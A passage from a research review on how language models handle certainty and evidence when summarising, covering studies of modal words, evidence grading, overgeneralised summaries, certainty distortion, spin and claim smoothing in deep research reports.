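Negated questions account for much of these poor results. Accuracy fell to 29% on questions that began "Does it not follow that", which an English speaker could easily read as an invitation to agree. On questions without a negation, Gemma 4 31B accepted 98% of the valid inferences and rejected 98% of the invalid ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 89% and rejected 87%. Hasan and colleagues had also turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could. The strongest models can therefore usually tell "probably" from "certainly" when the question has no negation. But 19 of the 29 models scored at or below chance even on those questions, and 17 of the 19 had 14 billion parameters or fewer.

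A model also has to recognise when a modal word has nothing to do with evidence, as in "participants may leave at any time", where "may" gives permission. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) examined how models separate the two senses of "may" and "must", but the largest model studied had 6.9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to current assistants.

### Facts, beliefs and the people who hold them

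A forecast is someone's belief about the future, so a summariser has to make clear whose belief it is. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used 30 stories of a type psychologists use to study how children understand false beliefs. In these stories, one character puts an object in a container, and another moves it without the first knowing. The models had to complete eight statements about each story with "know", "believe" or "doubt". Some statements were about where the object was, and others were about where a character thought it was.

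Choosing the right verb was harder for the models than choosing between "must" and "may". The small models chose correctly 36–57% of the time and the large ones 61–73%. Most models never completed all eight statements for a story correctly, and none did so for more than 5.6% of the stories. Accuracy was much higher for facts than for beliefs.

Larger tests found a similar weakness. Researchers put KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about knowledge and belief, to 24 leading models of the time (Stanford University, 2025). Even the strongest models often failed to recognise that a person held a false belief. A summariser would make the equivalent error if it corrected or dropped a mistaken forecast instead of reporting that the author had made it.

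Models react to phrases that indicate support. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) phrased each of 3,462 false statements, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 ways and checked whether 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters accepted them. On average, the models were less likely to accept a statement if it contained a hedge such as "might" or reported what somebody's brother believed, and more likely if it cited an authority such as a reference book.

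These reactions were not purely a sensible response to evidence. The models were also more likely to accept the false statement when commanded to remember it or when it was phrased as if for a small child, and neither adds support. A model's response to a hedge is therefore weak evidence that it recognises how well supported the claim is.

### Grading a claim without seeing the evidence

Several studies asked models to judge from a single sentence how strong the evidence for a claim was. An early one, *ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023), used 8,094 sentences from IPCC reports. The IPCC had marked each sentence with low, medium, high or very high confidence, and the models had to choose the level. The best result was 47% accuracy, and the models consistently overrated sentences that the IPCC had marked low or medium.

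A sentence from an IPCC report does not include the studies behind it, so a model has to remember them or guess from the wording. Longer reasoning may not make up for the missing evidence. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which tested models on 300 ClimateX sentences, reports that too much reasoning made the models' confidence judgements worse.

In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked whether a model contains information about evidence strength that does not appear in its output. The study used 20,611 medical claims, each with its evidence graded high, moderate, low or very low, and 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Some were general models, some had extra medical training and some had training in step-by-step reasoning.

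The method was a *linear probe*. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, or *activations*, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on these numbers while leaving the model itself unchanged. Tayebi Arasteh took the list *h* at the last token of each claim. For each grade *k*, the probe computes

> score for grade *k* = *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ

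For each of the four grades, the probe calculates a score by multiplying every number in *h* by a weight, then adding up the results and a constant. It then converts the four scores into probabilities. Training changes only the weights and constants. If the probe can grade claims that it did not see in training, the activations contain information related to the grade, though the language model may not use that information.

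The study measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the grade "low", this is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen low-grade claim a higher "low" score than a randomly chosen claim of another grade. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The median AUROC across the 22 models, averaged over the four grades, was 71.8%.

The models did far worse when Tayebi Arasteh asked them to state the grade. Their median accuracy was 22.2% without examples and 21.8% with eight, compared with 25% for random guessing among four grades. The stated grades had almost no correlation with the true ones. These figures exclude six models that did not give usable answers without examples. On the same claims, the probes had a median accuracy of about 47%.

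The signal the probes found came largely from the vocabulary of the claims, which counts against concluding that the models recognise evidence strength but fail to report it. In the study's controls, a classifier that only counted words and short sequences of letters, giving more weight to rarer ones, reached an AUROC of 78.9%, higher than any of the probes. Adding the activations to these counts did not improve the result for any of the 22 models. Hedges were only a small part of the signal, since the probes beat a classifier based on claim length, number of hedges and word frequency by about 11 points.

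The signal also failed to transfer. The claims came from three grading frameworks, and a probe trained on two scored 52.0% on the third, no better than one trained on shuffled grades. When Tayebi Arasteh held out whole medical topics, the median score was 58.0%, but scores for single topics ranged from 39% for excessive alcohol use to 100% for cardiovascular disease. The highest scores came from topics whose claims mostly shared one source, so the probe could succeed by recognising the source. Simply merging the existing corpora could allow the same shortcut.

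Larger models did not have a clearer signal either. Within the Qwen3 family, the smallest, 0.6-billion-parameter model gave the best probe result. Pushing a model's activations in the direction associated with higher grades changed its stated certainty no more than pushing them in a random direction.

The chance-level stated grades are hard to interpret as well, for three reasons:

- About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of randomised trials. Tayebi Arasteh sorted those trials into three bands by their risk-of-bias scores and graded the bands moderate, low and very low. The sentence that reports a trial's result need not contain any clue to its band, so an expert who saw only that sentence might also do badly.
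- The probes learned from 14,425 graded claims, while the models saw eight examples at most and had no other way to learn how the bands worked.
- Nearly half of the test claims were graded low, so a program that answered "low" every time would have been right 48.5% of the time, slightly more often than the typical probe.

The study therefore shows that these models cannot reproduce the grades from the claims alone, but not how well they would grade the evidence if they could read it.

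### Grading conclusions from a set of papers

In *CalBrief*, Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) used sets of papers instead of isolated claims. They took 96 conclusions, or "takeaways", from 16 packages of related papers on topics such as web-browsing agents and the safety of language models, and people checked the label on each. A takeaway was moderate if a benchmark or several consistent sources directly supported it (61 takeaways), and weak if the support was partial, indirect or contested (35 takeaways).

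The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash to label the takeaways. They first offered only "moderate" and "weak", and then added "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence". They scored the answers by *macro-F1*, which combines two quantities for each label. *Precision* (P) is the share of the takeaways given a label that deserved it, and *recall* (R) is the share of the takeaways deserving a label that received it. The F1 score for a label is

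> F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the labels, here "moderate" and "weak". This keeps a common label from hiding failure on a rare one. A program that always answered "moderate" would be right on 64% of the takeaways, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.39, because its F1 for "weak" would be zero.

The average macro-F1 fell from 0.530 with two label choices to 0.223 with four. Part of this drop came from the scoring, because no takeaway had "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence" as its correct label. A model therefore lost points whenever it chose either one, even for a takeaway with weak support.

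To separate this effect from poor judgement, Fu and colleagues merged the labels afterwards, for instance by counting both added labels as "weak". The table gives each model's macro-F1 with two choices and its best result after merging.

| Model | Two choices | Four choices, merged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.555 | 0.647 |
| GPT-4o | 0.622 | 0.608 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.550 | 0.513 |

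Merging worked better than the two-way choice only for Claude Sonnet, and that gain may be partly luck, since it is the best of four settings on just 96 takeaways. The other two models recovered most of what they had lost, which suggests that they could still separate stronger takeaways from weaker ones.

If a test of status labels contains no questions whose answers are truly unknown, a model can only lose points by answering "unknown", and developers who train against the test would teach the model never to use that label.

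Fu and colleagues also built a system, CalBrief, that assigns labels by fixed rules. A language model first extracts information about the papers, including what role each one plays and what evidence is missing. The rules then apply in order:

1. If no paper supports the takeaway, label it "insufficient evidence".
2. If a gap bears on the takeaway's scope, such as a lack of outside validation, or a mismatch between a benchmark and the ability in question is unresolved, label it "uncertain".
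3. If papers with at least two complementary roles support it and no serious gap remains, label it "moderate".
4. Otherwise, label it "weak".

The system downgraded nearly every takeaway. It kept the label on only 2 of the 61 moderate ones and changed 33 of the 35 weak ones to "insufficient evidence". Its macro-F1 was 0.041, far below that of a program that always answers "moderate".

Fu and colleagues attribute about 63% of the gap in macro-F1 between the two-choice prompts and CalBrief to the two added labels, about 1% to the information about gaps and scope, and about 36% to CalBrief's own rules. One recurring error they found was confusing limited scope with weak support. The rules penalised a takeaway about one benchmark because nobody had tested the method in real use, even if it made no claim about real use. By the same reasoning, the finding about 412 drivers in one city would become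 doubtful because no other city had run a trial, although the lack of a second trial weakens only claims about other cities. The status label should stay the same, and the details attached to it should record the limit.

The system labelled 54 takeaways "insufficient evidence", which under the first rule means it had found no supporting paper. But people had checked that each takeaway had at least some support, so the system probably also failed at the earlier step of linking papers to takeaways. A version of the system with a rule against downgrading for limited scope did no better.

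### Rating the evidence in whole papers

The most favourable result comes from models that read complete papers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) used 24 papers relevant to whether a virus resembling one found in mice causes breast cancer in people. Three of seven experts assessed each paper, as did GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They all answered a long questionnaire about the paper's methods, results and limitations, which included rating the strength of its evidence from 1 to 5.

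Most of the models' strength ratings were within one level of the experts' consensus. The Gemini models tended to rate the evidence slightly higher than the experts did, and GPT-5 slightly lower. This level of agreement is easy to reach, because a rater who gave every paper a 3 would be within one level of any rating from 2 to 4. The sample is also small, and all the experts worked at one university.

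The questionnaire tested kind of support more directly in a section on ten criteria for deciding whether a microbe causes cancer. Some criteria concern statistical association, while others require experimental or clinical evidence. GPT-5 applied them much as the experts did, but the Gemini models were far more lenient. One paper only compared changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that it met eight of the criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged that it met all ten. Both treated the correlation as if it were an experiment, and even credited the paper with evidence that prevention works.

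Readers can also give similar ratings after noticing different things. A human evaluator had found 13 contradictions in the papers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found one of them in the full text, and the other two models found none. Given only the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 11. The models could evidently recognise most of these contradictions but did not pick them out of a whole paper. They also reported some real contradictions that the evaluator had missed, along with a few that did not exist.

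### Why the results differ

The four studies of evidence strength differ in several ways at once.

| Study | What the models judged | Source of the correct grades | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacombe and colleagues | Single sentences | IPCC authors | Exact match, four levels | At most 47% |
| Tayebi Arasteh | Single sentences | Mostly a ranking of trials by risk of bias | Exact match, four grades | Median of 22% |
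| Fu and colleagues | Takeaways from packages of papers | Human-checked labels | Macro-F1, two labels | Average of 0.53 |
| *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* | Full papers | Three experts per paper | Distance on a five-point scale | Mostly within one level |

Models most plausibly did better with full papers because they could see the evidence. Judging a study usually requires seeing its sample size, controls and statistics as well as its conclusion. The studies also used different models and prompts. Tayebi Arasteh used open models with at most 70 billion parameters and asked for a one-word grade, while the models in the cancer study included GPT-5, ran at their highest reasoning setting and answered detailed questions about each paper along the way. Finally, the scoring differed, since a rating one level from the consensus counts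 as good agreement on a five-point scale but as an error in a test of exact matches.

None of the studies varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. A better test would give one model the same claims twice, first alone and then with the full papers, and have experts grade them on the same scale both times.

Someone building a summariser should give the model the source when it judges a claim. Good models can usually tell whether a few stated facts settle a question, and some can rate the evidence in a full paper roughly as experts do, though they miss flaws that should affect the rating. Models are less reliable at distinguishing beliefs from facts. None of these studies tested whether a model can sort statements from real papers into theorems, findings, forecasts and open questions.

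All of this evidence comes from reading tasks, in which models chose words, assigned grades or answered set questions about a text. A model that can tell "may" from "must" in such a test could still replace one with the other when it writes a summary.

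## How often do summaries of a single text overstate it?

Language models often overstate a text when they summarise or rewrite it. The measured rate ranges from about zero to almost three-quarters, depending on the model, the task and what the researchers counted. Most of the evidence comes from two large tests. One checked whether summaries stated findings more broadly than their sources did, and the other checked expressed certainty. Neither tested whether summaries kept theorems, measurements, forecasts and open questions distinct.

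### Findings that become too broad

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 summarized 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 summarized 100 full medical articles. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the rates of overstatement may not hold for current assistants.

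Two researchers read each text for three kinds of statement that extend a result beyond the people or things studied:

- A *generic* statement describes a whole category without a quantity such as "many" or "75%", as in "parental warmth is protective".
- A *present-tense* statement turns something that happened in a study into something that happens generally. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain type of early heartbeat. In ChatGPT's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
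- A *recommendation* turns a description into advice. For example, a finding that patients benefit from a therapy becomes a statement that doctors should recommend it.

A text counted as generalised if it contained at least one such statement. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them, and agreement was high (kappa of 0.79 to 0.95). Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether each summary was broader than its source, not whether the evidence justified a broad statement.

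Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one, both with a plain request for a summary and with a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
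| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Across all the abstracts, six of the ten models generalised significantly more often than the abstracts did. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models. Newer models mostly did worse than older ones, and models rarely made the opposite mistake of narrowing a claim. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o's summaries were broader than the original for 48 of the medical abstracts and narrower for 3.

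These counts give small and large changes equal weight. DeepSeek made a change few readers would notice when it replaced "was associated" with "is associated" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery and cancer, and it still described the patients as adults with obesity. LLaMA 3.3 made a far more serious change when it summarized a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The trial found that weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and did not mention the placebo or the 26 weeks.

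Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise medical research for other experts. The expert summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles themselves. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did, with an odds ratio of 4.85 against the expert summaries. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that the models generalised 4.85 times as often. If 30% of the expert summaries contained a generalised conclusion, this odds ratio would put the models at about 68%, a little over twice the rate.

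*Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generic scientific claims. The models rated these claims more highly than either group of people did. The paper suggests that models may overuse generics in summaries because they overrate how convincing generics are, but it did not test this link.

### Wording that becomes more certain

A summary can keep the scope of a finding and still sound too sure of it. Belem and colleagues tested this with five mostly newer models, using their LLM judge to compare each rewrite with its source. They defined *certainty distortion* as the share of rewrites whose certainty differs from that of the source:

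> certainty distortion = (number of pairs with δ ≠ 0) / (number of pairs)

The judge scores δ, the difference in certainty between the rewrite and its source, from −2 to 2. The measure counts shifts in both directions, so only pairs with a positive δ, where the rewrite sounds more certain than the source, might be overclaims.

The models paraphrased 397 one-sentence findings from SPICED, the collection of findings matched with news stories and tweets, and also rewrote them as if for *The New York Times*. They paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for their hedges, and also simplified all 800 for patients. The first four columns of figures show certainty distortion. The last two show how many rewrites became more certain for each one that became less certain.

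| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | X-rays, paraphrased | X-rays, simplified | Ratio for findings | Ratio for X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
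| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it on both kinds of text. GPT-5.4 nano had this bias only on X-ray sentences, and Llama did not have it.

Many of these shifts are slight, and agreement among human annotators was only about 0.25. In an early trial, the judge found a difference in 13 of 100 pairs that the researchers had constructed to be equally certain, so some of the measured distortion is probably noise. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs in which the judge called one text *clearly* more certain, distortion in the news rewrites fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. These lower figures are probably closer to what an ordinary reader would notice. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

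Some of the rewrites matter for status labels. In one paper's claim that a single meal had a lasting effect, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves". A system that assigned labels from wording alone might then mark an experimental finding as proven.

Larger models still distorted certainty. On the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 55.7% of its rewrites, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 69.5% and GPT-5.4 in 46.1%. But GPT-5.4 raised certainty in only 15.1% of its rewrites and lowered it about twice as often. Its main error was therefore excessive caution, which the total distortion rate doesn't show.

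Belem and colleagues also had models paraphrase their own output, up to five times. With X-ray sentences, the share of Claude Haiku 4.5's paraphrases that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedges per 100 words, so the models had more to remove, which may explain the difference, though the researchers did not establish this. An assistant that summarises its own notes could make them sound more certain in the same way.

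In the part of the study closest to ordinary summarising, models paraphrased 500 whole abstracts or condensed them to one sentence. Certainty changed in 15–25% of the claims that the judge could match between the abstract and the model's version, a lower rate than for single findings. But the bias towards overstatement was much stronger, as increases in certainty were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. Nobody has compared this version of the judge with human readers, so these figures are less reliable than the ones for single sentences.

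### Why the two studies disagree about settings and prompts

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a low *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding. In their data, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that switching from ordinary random sampling to greedy decoding increased distortion by 9–20%, depending on the model, and that most of the added shifts were towards certainty.

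Both results could be right, because the studies measured different things. ChatGPT's full sentence about coffee began "The results suggest that". Peters and Chin-Yee counted it as an overgeneralisation because it was in the present tense, but it arguably sounds less certain than the abstract, which stated the result without hedging. A summary can also become more certain while keeping the same scope and tense, as when a model changes "The drug may have helped these patients" to "The drug helped these patients".

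The tasks also differed. A model summarising an abstract can reuse its wording, and a less random model may stay closer to that wording. Belem and colleagues told the models to avoid copying phrases when paraphrasing findings. A model that has to replace "appears to be" may use the most common alternative, which could easily be "is". This explanation is untested, and the evidence for low temperature is fairly weak because only 400 of the summaries used temperature 0.

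The studies also disagree about prompts. In the first study, telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, and the effect on DeepSeek was very large. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, just as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. Another possibility is that the prompt led to longer summaries, which had more chances to include a broad statement. A single one was enough for a summary to count as generalised.

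Belem and colleagues added three instructions in turn: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average share of rewrites that changed the source's certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The first two instructions, which are general requests like the accuracy prompt in the other study, left the bias towards certainty in place. The third mainly balanced the errors, making increases and decreases in certainty about equally common.

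A prompt should probably name the property to preserve. Peters and Chin-Yee similarly suggest that developers instruct models to report results in the past tense, though they did not test this. Results also vary by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, generalised less often when asked for accuracy. Anyone building a summariser therefore needs to test the prompt and temperature on the model they plan to use, and to score scope and certainty separately.

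### How people compare

Human writers also exaggerate, especially when they have something to promote. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. 40% of the releases gave more direct advice than the paper did, and a third made a stronger causal claim from a correlation than the paper did. Of the releases about animals, cells or simulations, 36% went further than the paper in applying the results to people.

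When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. A later replication with the same title found this pattern for causal claims but not for advice. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) suggest that the advice result failed to replicate because exaggerated advice is hard to define, since advice suited to a newspaper reader may legitimately differ from advice in a journal.

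Bratton and colleagues also found that causal overstatement in press releases fell from 28% in the first half of 2014 to 13% in the first half of 2015, just after the original study appeared. The drop may have been due to chance or other changes, but it shows that the rate of exaggeration in short, appealing texts is not fixed.

Whether models do worse than people depends on which people they are compared with. The odds ratio of 4.85 compares models with medical experts who write for other experts, and press officers would be a much easier standard to beat. Belem and colleagues applied their judge to the human-written news versions of their 397 findings and measured a distortion of 23.9%, compared with 44–75% for the five models. This comparison isn't fair either, because the journalists worked from more than one sentence and weren't told to preserve its meaning. No study here gave people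 and models the same texts and instructions.

### Overclaiming that begins in the source

Both studies of models score each summary against its source, so a summary that repeats the source's exaggeration gets a perfect score. Exaggerated sources are common. Bratton and colleagues estimate that 40% of 168 papers with only correlational evidence already made causal claims. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* describes a review of the 50 health studies shared most online. The reviewers judged that 34% of the papers and 48% of the media articles overstated the evidence for a causal link.

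Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested models on abstracts from 30 cancer trials. The treatments had no statistically significant effect on the main outcome, but the abstracts presented them favourably, a practice called *spin*. Each abstract had a neutral version. One spun abstract concluded that a breast cancer treatment was "at least as effective" as the alternative, while the neutral version said it "was not more effective".

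All 22 models rated the treatments as more beneficial after reading the spun version, and by a wider margin than human experts in an earlier study, whose ratings differed by 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The spin carried over into the plain-language summaries the models wrote. Three models that scored these summaries rated treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from a spun abstract. Those three models were themselves susceptible to spin, so their scores may exaggerate how much a human reader would be misled.

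The models could often recognise spin when asked about it directly. They judged correctly whether an abstract contained it 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 97% of the time. Yun and colleagues also found that prompts could reduce the effect of spin on the models' ratings. A summariser could therefore check for spin as a separate step before it writes.

A summary's certainty also depends on which part of a paper the model reads. If the article is paywalled, the model may have only the abstract, and Thelwall found that abstracts often state the main claim more strongly than discussions do. Adding the conclusions might not help, because they sometimes stated the claim most strongly. The discussion is a better place to look for the limits of a finding.

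Abstracts themselves may contain fewer hedges than they used to. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) collected 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences and compared abstracts from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The frequency of hedges such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The abstracts average 177 words, so the rate fell from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four.

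Words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" barely changed in frequency. Jang and colleagues argue that a change in research norms should have made these words more common too, and that the pattern fits writers using language models that remove cautious wording. But they did not identify which abstracts a model had helped to write. In an earlier count that Thelwall cites, hedges in the journal *Science* were already declining between 1997 and 2021, mostly before such tools existed, so language models may have sped up an older trend.

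### What a summary can safely leave out

A summary has to drop details, and many can be dropped without distorting the source. If a detail only adds information, omitting it leaves a weaker claim that the source still supports. But omitting a detail that limits a claim makes the claim stronger, and the source may not support it. The table gives an example of a harmless omission and of each kind of harmful change.

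| Type of change | Source | Summary or rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless omission | At either of two weekly doses, dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | The same sentence without "at either of two weekly doses" (invented) |
| Change of scope | The same finding | Dulaglutide is an effective and safe option for young people with type 2 diabetes (LLaMA 3.3) |
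| Change of strength | The culture of a medical specialty "appears to" influence antibiotic decisions | The culture of a specialty does influence them (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Change of status | Vitamin D and exercise "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat | Vitamin D and exercise "significantly reduced" abdominal fat (Claude Haiku 4.5) |

In the last row, the model turned a statement about what a treatment would do into a report of what it did. The study may well have measured such a reduction, but the sentence the model received did not include that result.

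Whether a detail limits a claim can depend on the subject. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), which is mainly about reports drawn from many documents, cites earlier work in which summaries of medical evidence overgeneralised by leaving out a disease's subtype. The subtype determines which patients the finding covers, though a general reader might mistake it for a technicality.

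A summary can also mislead by leaving out a finding. In the breast cancer trial, patients who responded to the treatment stayed in remission or improved for longer, but the disease did not take significantly longer to progress among patients overall. A summary that reported only the first result would suggest that the treatment had succeeded, even though every sentence was accurate. Checking individual claims would not catch this, so a summariser also needs a rule to always include the main outcome.

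A summary can be short without overstating its source. The experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* condensed entire articles without generalising significantly more than the articles did. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound too certain, but the problem remained among rewrites within one word of the source's length. In the news task, several models made about half of these more certain than the source.

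## What happens when an assistant combines many sources?

An assistant that combines many sources can overstate what they show even when every sentence has a supporting citation. Take the invented trial in which route advice cut driving time by 7%, and suppose a trial in a second city found that a congestion charge cut it by 10%. A report could cite each trial correctly and then conclude that advice and charges together cut driving time by 17%. No one has tested the two together, and drivers who leave the car at home because of the charge have no use for the advice. The combined saving is a prediction, so it needs a different status label from the two measured results it rests on.

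Most of the evidence on this problem comes from *deep research systems*, which write long cited reports. Researchers have tested whether the conclusions of such reports are too strong, whether their citations are accurate, and whether medical answers express the right degree of certainty. None of these tests measured whether a report distinguished between theorems, measurements, forecasts and open questions.

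### How SmoothScore works

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett call the problem *smoothing* in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, published in October 2026. A conclusion is smoothed if it draws on several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. Their method, SmoothScore, uses language models for every step:

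1. **Extract the conclusions.** A model picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and copies each one with its hedges and conditions.
2. **Gather evidence on both sides.** A "support agent" searches every document the report cites for findings that back the conclusion. A "skeptic agent" searches the same documents for findings that contradict, limit or qualify it.
3. **Group the evidence by aspect.** A model lists the topics on which the documents bear on the conclusion, such as cost or accuracy, and files each finding under one of them. Opposing findings on the same topic then sit side by side.
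4. **Score the conclusion from 1 to 5.** An LLM judge decides how much someone would have to change the conclusion to make it faithful to the evidence.

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change the scope, comparison or confidence |
| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the whole conclusion |
| 5 | Replace it |

A score of 3 or more counts as materially overstated, and 4 or more as severely overstated.

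In one worked example, a report forecast that reinforcement learning would become a mainstream part of training models to reason, especially where an automatic check can score the answers. The agents extracted 61 findings in favour and 77 against. One model's score on a mathematics competition had risen from 15.6% to 77.9% during such training, but another team had built a strong reasoning model from 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning. The judge still gave the forecast a 2, because most of the objections were about where the method works and did not make wide adoption unlikely. The judge's instructions also forbid deciding by the number of findings on each side.

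### Results for seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues scored 5,674 conclusions from 868 reports that seven systems wrote to answer 125 questions. The questions came from four existing test sets, so each range in the table runs from a system's score on its best set to its score on its worst.

| System | Materially overstated | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
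| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

Gemini also cited the most documents, about 31 to 49 per report, compared with 9 to 20 for the two GPT models. Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more. But within a single system, reports that cited more documents were hardly any worse, so the number of sources is probably not the main cause.

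The percentages depend heavily on the judge, GPT-5. To check it, two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. The judge gave the same score as one researcher 56% of the time and was within one point 93% of the time, about as close as the two researchers were to each other (58% and 96%). However, when the judge gave a score of 3 or more, meaning the conclusion was materially overstated, the same researcher agreed that it was only 62% of the time.

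The 73 conclusions came from Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini. The judge was more lenient than the researcher towards Luna and harsher towards the other two, so the real gaps between systems may be smaller than they appear in the table. Luna and the judge both come from OpenAI, so the judge may be biased towards Luna. Two judges from other companies, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave higher scores throughout but ranked the three systems in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

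### Three ways a conclusion outgrows its sources

The researchers saw three patterns across the systems. One, *unsupported composition*, joins separately supported findings into a conclusion that nobody has tested, as in the traffic example. One report claimed that combining three techniques for making large language models cheaper to run ensures that enormous models stay fast, a claim that scored 3. The cited documents showed that each technique can cut costs in some settings, but none reported a test of all three together, and each technique can add delays of its own.

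*Scope expansion* removes the conditions under which a result held. Peters and Chin-Yee counted this error in summaries of single papers. One report included the claim, which scored 4, that models based on self-attention need far fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting. Self-attention relates every part of an input to every other part, and overfitting means fitting the training data too closely. In the cited documents, some image models of this type did well with less computing in particular comparisons, but others had at least as many parameters as competing models and could overfit more when training data was scarce.

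*Premature closure* means presenting a partial result as final. One report described a method for institutions to train a shared model without pooling their data as one that "fundamentally resolves" the problems caused by differences in their data, while strictly preserving privacy. According to the cited documents, the method eases both problems, but performance still drops as the data differ more, and privacy attacks remain possible. The claim scored 5. A system that took its labels from this report would mark an open problem as solved.

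The wording of the question also seemed to affect how much the model overstated its claims. It overstated more when someone asked which of two approaches was more promising, perhaps because a model that has to choose one leaves out the evidence against it. Requests for an overview of a topic had a similar effect, because the model could generalise from one finding to the whole field.

### Reading the sources and asking for calibration

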